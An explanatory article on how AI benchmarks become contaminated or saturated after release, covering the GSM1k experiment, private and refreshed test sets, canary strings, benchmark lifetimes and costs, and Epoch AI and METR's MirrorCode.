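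## What happens to a benchmark after release

GPQA was written for research on oversight, but most people now use it to compare models. For them it is existing data, with a task, sample and labels that somebody else chose. The same happens to any purpose-built dataset that becomes popular, and its later users miss much of the benefit its makers got from designing it for their own purpose.

When people reuse a benchmark to answer a new question, its items fit that question less closely. GPQA, for example, emphasises specialised knowledge, which affects the results when people use it to measure scientific ability. Later users also know less about the data than its makers did. They can download the final items and labels, but rarely the discarded drafts, the annotators' complaints or the reasons for a rule. Good documentation supplies some of this missing information.

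When a team finishes writing new questions, no model has trained on them, so a model can only answer them using what it learned elsewhere. After the questions are published, people outside the AI companies can no longer be sure that a model hasn't trained on them, even if the benchmark is well documented.

### How test items get into training data

The most obvious form of contamination is a direct copy. People upload public test sets to code repositories, quote the questions in blog posts and print examples in papers, and developers then collect these pages from the web as training data. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) notes that developers often work hard to keep test items out of the training data, for example by removing text that shares too many word sequences with a test item.

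Such a filter can miss near copies. In one GSM8K problem, James writes a 3-page letter to two friends twice a week, and the model must calculate how many pages he writes in a year (3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624). A Spanish translation, or a version in which Maria sends 4-page reports to five clients, shares few words with the original but gives practice in the same calculation. Other filters compare meaning instead of wording, but then the developer has to decide how much similarity to allow, and a model that has practised on thousands of such problems may simply have learned arithmetic.

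A model's training data may also include the source material. The fixes behind SWE-bench were in the projects' public histories before the benchmark existed, and most of QuALITY's stories were already on Project Gutenberg. Found data therefore already has this problem at release, unlike items written from scratch.

Scores can also be misleadingly high even when no test items have leaked. Developers may collect training problems in the style of a popular benchmark, or train several versions of a model and release the one that scores best on it. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) uses the slang term "benchmaxxing" for prioritizing high scores over the abilities they are supposed to measure.

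### The GSM1k experiment

Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wanted to know how much of models' success on GSM8K came from memorisation. They commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that resemble GSM8K's as closely as possible. A model should do equally well on both sets if it has learned to solve such problems, and worse on GSM1k if it has memorised GSM8K.

The annotators saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve, and wrote a new problem that took that many steps. They were not allowed to use language models or paraphrase the examples. They wrote 2,108 problems. Other annotators then solved each one without seeing the answer, and the team discarded about a third because the two answers differed. A final audit left 1,375. The team dropped another 170 so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K, because models tend to do worse with larger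 numbers.

Several checks suggest that GSM1k and GSM8K are well matched. When 19 people tried to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five, they were right 21.8 per cent of the time, close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, so the GSM1k problems are no harder and may be slightly easier. Two models whose training data predates GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets, though at least one of them, GPT-2, could solve hardly any problems from either.

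Zhang and colleagues tested 63 models between April and July 2024. In their main test, each model first saw five worked examples from GSM8K's training set. They repeated the test with examples from elsewhere and a different answer format. The table shows accuracy in the main test and the drop from GSM8K to GSM1k in both tests. A negative drop means the model did better on the new problems.

| Model | GSM8K (%) | GSM1k (%) | Drop, main test | Drop, second test |
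|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Phi-3 Medium (128k) | 86.9 | 82.5 | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7 | 89.2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |

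Zhang and colleagues conclude that several families of mostly small models, including Phi and Mistral, had systematically inflated scores, and that the strongest models of the time did not.

The overall pattern is more reliable than the figure for any one model. For a model that scores around 80 per cent, the difference between the two sets has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a drop of less than 3 points could be chance. In the main test, 20 of the 63 models dropped by at least 3 points. Only eight did so in both tests, among them Yi-6B-Chat, Math-Shepherd and two small Phi models. The format also strongly affected some models' scores. DeepSeek's mathematics model scored 18.7 per cent on GSM8K in the main test and 76.0 per cent in the second, and its 6.4-point drop appeared only in the second.

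Even the models with inflated scores could do arithmetic. Phi-2 scored about 6 points lower in the main test but still solved half of the new problems, nearly as many as a model 25 times its size.

Memorisation explains only part of the drops. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has trained on, so Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to GSM8K's test problems. Scores tended to drop more for models that assigned higher probabilities, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops even though it assigned the problems a fairly low probability. It had trained on synthetic data about the individual steps of solutions, which may have taught it GSM8K's patterns without the problems themselves. The Llemma models' scores hardly dropped, although their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data.

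The strongest models may have done well because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or because a model that reasons well enough can solve new problems whether or not it was trained on the old ones. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of inflation, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for only one model. If the second explanation is right, contamination distorts scores most while a benchmark is still hard for the models being tested.

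### Private tests, new items and canary strings

The most direct defence is to keep the test set private. Zhang and colleagues withheld GSM1k, but promised to release it by June 2025, or sooner if three unrelated open models reached 95 per cent on it. They recommend that other builders make similar commitments. GSM1k was not completely secret, because their paper prints 50 of the problems and testing a company's model meant sending the problems to the company. They expected companies not to train on the problems, but kept a few extra in reserve.

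Other builders publish a sample of their questions and keep the rest private. Google DeepMind did this with Humanity's First Exam, a set of questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture are not steaming. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 text and picture prompts in groups of four similar ones. According to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), 432 of the prompts are private.

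Outsiders cannot check hidden questions for mistakes. FutureHouse and Alibaba could find so many errors in Humanity's Last Exam because its questions were public. Users also have to trust whoever holds the questions. Google DeepMind knows the hidden prompts in Humanity's First Exam and ranks its own models against its competitors' models. This isn't evidence of cheating, but an independent holder would be easier to trust.

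Refreshing a benchmark means replacing old items with new ones that current models cannot have seen. Google DeepMind is running a public contest until 15 December 2026 to collect everyday questions that models still get wrong. Refreshing keeps the test open to inspection, but the builder must pay to write and check new items each time. GSM1k cost about $180,000, or $149 per problem, including the experiments on difficulty. Scores on different versions are comparable only if the new items are as hard as the old ones or someone retests the earlier models. Matching the difficulty took Zhang and colleagues a good deal of work.

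A program can produce new items much more cheaply by changing the numbers in a problem every time a model takes the test, so no model will have seen the exact item before. But Zhang and colleagues point out that these variations cover only a tiny part of the possible problems. A model that has learned the method for a problem about James's letters can solve every version of it and still fail at one about train timetables.

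A canary string is a long random sequence of characters that a builder puts in every file of a dataset. Developers can search their training data for it and exclude any file that contains it. If a model can complete the string from its first half, it has almost certainly trained on a copy of the data. The string is easy to add and works on a fully public dataset, but only if developers look for it. Someone who pastes a question into a forum will probably leave the string out, and it doesn't mark translations, imitations or source material. It is a sensible precaution for the public part of a benchmark, but a private part offers much stronger protection.

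Epoch AI has tried two unusual defences. One of its benchmarks consists of puzzles from a game that Epoch AI does not name, so developers cannot easily prepare for it. Another, FrontierMath: Open Problems, contains unsolved mathematical problems whose solutions a program can check, so there is no answer to leak until somebody solves one.

### How long benchmarks last

A private test can still saturate, because models may become good at the task. Models passed GLUE's human baseline about a year after its release. The table shows some later benchmarks.

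| Benchmark | Released | Later result | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Late 2021 | Best models above 95% by June 2024 | About 2½ years |
| GPQA | Late 2023 | Saturated by late 2025 | About 2 years |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | OpenAI stopped reporting it in February 2026 | 18 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Early 2025 | 74.2%, with tools, in November 2026 | Nearly 2 years |
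| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 2026 | Best system at 99.4% on release | None |

These benchmarks did not all end for the same reason. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified because of contamination and faulty tasks, not because models had solved it. The date for GPQA is the judgement of Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team.

Humanity's Last Exam still has some headroom. The best model scored 8 per cent when the benchmark came out in early 2025, and a model announced in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) now scores 74.2 per cent. Tools account for some of that increase. The remaining headroom is smaller than 26 points because some of the official answers are wrong.

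A stricter scoring rule can keep an easy test useful for longer. On Humanity's First Exam, the five best models answer 96 to 98 per cent of the prompts correctly on a single try, which leaves little room to tell them apart. Kelly and colleagues also measure how often a model answers all four prompts in a group correctly. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time would get all four right about 89 per cent of the time (0.97⁴) if its errors were independent. On this stricter measure, the same five models range from 80.5 to 92.4 per cent. The rule suits claims about how reliable a model is, but not claims about what it can do at its best.

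### Whether expensive benchmarks still pay

Short lifetimes make it harder to justify a large budget. On Epoch AI's podcast, the host put the pessimists' case to Burnham and Tom Adamczewski, a research engineer who builds benchmarks at Epoch. The argument was that FrontierMath took great effort and was approaching saturation after a year or two, and that new benchmarks can now cost millions of dollars and take months to build while models keep improving.

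The time a benchmark takes to build can matter more than its price. Suppose a benchmark costs $1 million and takes six months to build. If models master its tasks 18 months after work starts, it is useful for a year and costs about $83,000 per month of use. If they master them after eight months, it is useful for only two months and costs $500,000 per month.

Adamczewski accepts that costs are rising, but argues that the benefits may rise as fast. As AI becomes more powerful, it matters more to know what it can do, and if every other benchmark were saturated, the one that still separated models would be extremely valuable. Burnham suggests comparing spending on benchmarks with the revenue of AI companies. Burnham also considers a benchmark useful even if models solve all of it on the day of its release, because it shows that models can do that kind of task. However, such a benchmark can't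 track further progress, so it is no use to anyone who paid for a way to compare future models.

Their argument depends on what a benchmark reveals, and Adamczewski is less confident about that. Adamczewski says that someone told in 2020 that AI would answer half of GPQA's questions might have expected much larger economic effects than followed. Adamczewski also guesses that GDPval cost millions of dollars and notes that productivity statistics do not seem to reflect its scores. Burnham replies that GDPval's tasks are self-contained, so success on them is evidence about other self-contained tasks and never implied that AI would automate whole jobs. On this view, an expensive benchmark can be worth its price, but only to someone who needs to know about the tasks it contains. Epoch AI makes benchmarks, so its staff have an interest in whether benchmarks are worth the money.

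Burnham's most practical suggestion is to publish a small trial version first, made of items from the harder end of the planned range. If the best model solves all 20 items in a randomly drawn trial, its true success rate on such items is probably above 86 per cent, because a model with an 86 per cent success rate would solve all 20 only about 5 per cent of the time. At $255 per expert question, the builder has then lost about $5,000 instead of the $255,000 that 1,000 questions would cost. Some trials cost almost nothing. At a staff gathering, Epoch AI's team laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the instructions first used each part. The best models were right about 40 per cent of the time.

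AI can also shorten the building time. When pressed, Adamczewski guessed that AI doubled the speed of benchmark work, but warned that people estimate this badly. In the example above, building the benchmark in three months instead of six would extend its useful life from two months to five, and cut the cost per useful month from $500,000 to $200,000. The gain is smaller when the hard part is having the idea. For FrontierMath: Open Problems, Burnham says, AI is not much help in finding problems that are interesting, unsolved and checkable by a program.

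### MirrorCode

MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with the AI evaluation organisation METR, uses existing programs for a new task. A model has to rebuild a program without seeing its source code or having internet access. It gets the program's documentation and some example tests, and can run the original any number of times. *MirrorCode* lists 25 target programs, from simple Unix utilities to interpreters for programming languages.

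The original program also supplies the labels, since whatever it outputs for a given input is the correct answer. The builders can therefore add tests without paying anyone to work out the answers. They took tests from the program's own test suite and from real-world data, and wrote others with the help of language models. Epoch AI hides an average of 34 per cent of the tests, so a model can't pass by storing a list of expected outputs. A task counts as solved only if the new program passes every test.

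This avoids a major weakness of SWE-bench, whose tests sometimes required details that the task description left out. In MirrorCode, a model that is unsure about a detail can run the original program to check. The drawback is a very literal standard of correctness. The best versions of gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which strictly counts as failing, though Epoch AI treats them as near-perfect. Claude Opus 4.7 needed 14 hours and $251 for this task, which Epoch AI believes would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI.

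The builders can make the benchmark harder by choosing a larger program. Some targets already have roughly 100,000 lines, and Adamczewski points out that the Linux kernel has tens of millions. But models caught up with the smaller programs faster than Adamczewski had planned, and many early tasks were saturated before the benchmark came out. In *MirrorCode*, Rein (2026) announced preliminary results in April under a title stating that AI can already do "some weeks-long coding tasks". When the full benchmark appeared in June, The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56 per cent and that every model failed the most complex tasks. The leaderboard now excludes the small programs.

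A benchmark like this is expensive to run, though annotation is a minor expense. The leaderboard uses 15 programs in two programming languages, with three attempts at each, for 90 runs per model. At $251 a run, testing one model would cost about $22,600. One run on one of the largest programs took 19 days and cost $2,600.

Using existing programs as targets brings back the problem of contamination, because the programs are open source and models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI tested models for signs of memorisation. Models rebuilt several programs they showed no signs of having memorised and failed at some they did, which suggests that memory was not the main reason for their success. Models also do nearly as well when writing in less common programming languages, where memorised code would help little. Epoch AI still cannot rule out that memory helps. It keeps three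 of the 25 programs private, but that is too few to detect a small difference between familiar and unfamiliar code.

MirrorCode's tasks are also unusually precise, since the model can always find out exactly what the program should do. Most work comes with vaguer instructions, and models have more room to improve on it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI's staff, and no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.
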